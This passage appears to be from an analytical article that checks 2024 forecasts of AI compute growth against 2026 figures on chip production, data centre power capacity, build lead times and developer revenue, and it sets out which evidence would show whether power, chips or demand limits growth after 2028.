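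**Chips.** Production has grown at a rate in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI forecast in 2024. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, on the present trend, will add about 33 million in 2026. Even if annual shipments then stayed at their 2026 level, the total would pass 100 million in 2028, two years earlier than needed to meet the forecast.

Epoch AI was less accurate about where the shortage would appear. It thought advanced wafers were unlikely to be the main limit and assumed AI would take about 20% of them. But by 2026, TSMC could not make enough 3-nanometre wafers to meet demand. Epoch AI had mentioned that AI might come to dominate TSMC's newest processes, but left this out of its main projection.

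Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 has less power, at 946 MW, but more computing capacity. Cooling and other losses bring New Carlisle's total to about 1.2 GW, so a single site reached the low end of the range forecast for 2030 four years early. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW for hardware in 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total.

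The forecast for companies also looks low. On Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, the American company with the most power for AI would have about 10 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal plans call for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Plans often slip, but OpenAI would still beat the forecast if it reached that level two years late.

**The slowdown forecasts.** Nesov's figure for 2026 was accurate. He expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, and the site's 824 megawatts in November are enough for about 430,000. Abilene probably cost somewhat more than he expected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the cost of the Colossus 2 site at $35.8 billion, and at the same cost per megawatt, Abilene's present capacity would cost about $31 billion.

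His 2028 system would be equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion, expected to be the largest single site in January 2028, should have only 3.7 million. OpenAI's planned capacity across all its sites would be equivalent to more than 10 million, so staying near the trend would probably require training one model across several sites with most of the company's chips.

Lead times have not slowed spending yet. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, whereas growth would be about 1.8-fold a year if a tenfold increase took a year longer than before. Some lead times have also been shorter than feared. The article says Hyperion was expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030 with over 1.5 GW, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have 1.632 GW for hardware in 2028.

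That tests the argument only partly, because lead times for new factories will matter more once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Growth in new capacity has fallen to about 2.5-fold a year, but this does not show that the slowdown forecasts were right, because Epoch AI's expected range already included that rate before the fall was visible. A further fall would support those forecasts. Epoch AI sees signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

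### Where the forecasters disagree

The forecasters disagree about which input is hardest to expand. Epoch AI ranked power as the main constraint in 2024, but thought it easier to increase than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. The commenter who answered Nesov expects factories to become the limit around 2028, and the article on lead times also treats new factories as the slowest step.

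If chips pile up in warehouses while developers wait for grid connections, electricity is the tighter limit. Finished data centres with power but no chips would suggest that chip production is. Falling rental prices and cancelled orders while both chips and power are available would support Nesov's view. Rental prices rose in 2026, but that is weak evidence about 2029.

How much customers will pay matters most for the years after 2028. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do even part of that work would justify investments of trillions of dollars. Its early test was whether a model such as GPT-5 would bring in more than $20 billion within a year of release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company's annual revenue run rate rose from about $21 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026. OpenAI's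 total revenue in the year after the release probably exceeded $20 billion, though some of it came from other models.

A harder test is whether a developer orders a system costing several hundred billion dollars for 2030. Given the lead times, it would have to commit by about 2027 or 2028. Nesov's ceiling is probably too low if revenue is still multiplying then, but he is probably right if the leading developers have working $100 billion systems and put off the next step.

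The forecasters also leave open whether AI will speed up its own supply chain. Nesov forecasts a slowdown only if AI has not reached "transformative" abilities by about 2030, and Epoch AI accepts that robots and automated design could shorten lead times. Construction times are a better measure of this than programming speed, because faster programming does not shorten a five-year wait for a gas turbine. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track how long data centres take to reach a gigawatt after building starts. If those times fell sharply, and new chip factories opened in one year instead of two or three, the case for a slowdown would lose its main premise. If they do not change while each new step costs ten times as much, growth should start to slow even with plenty of willing buyers.
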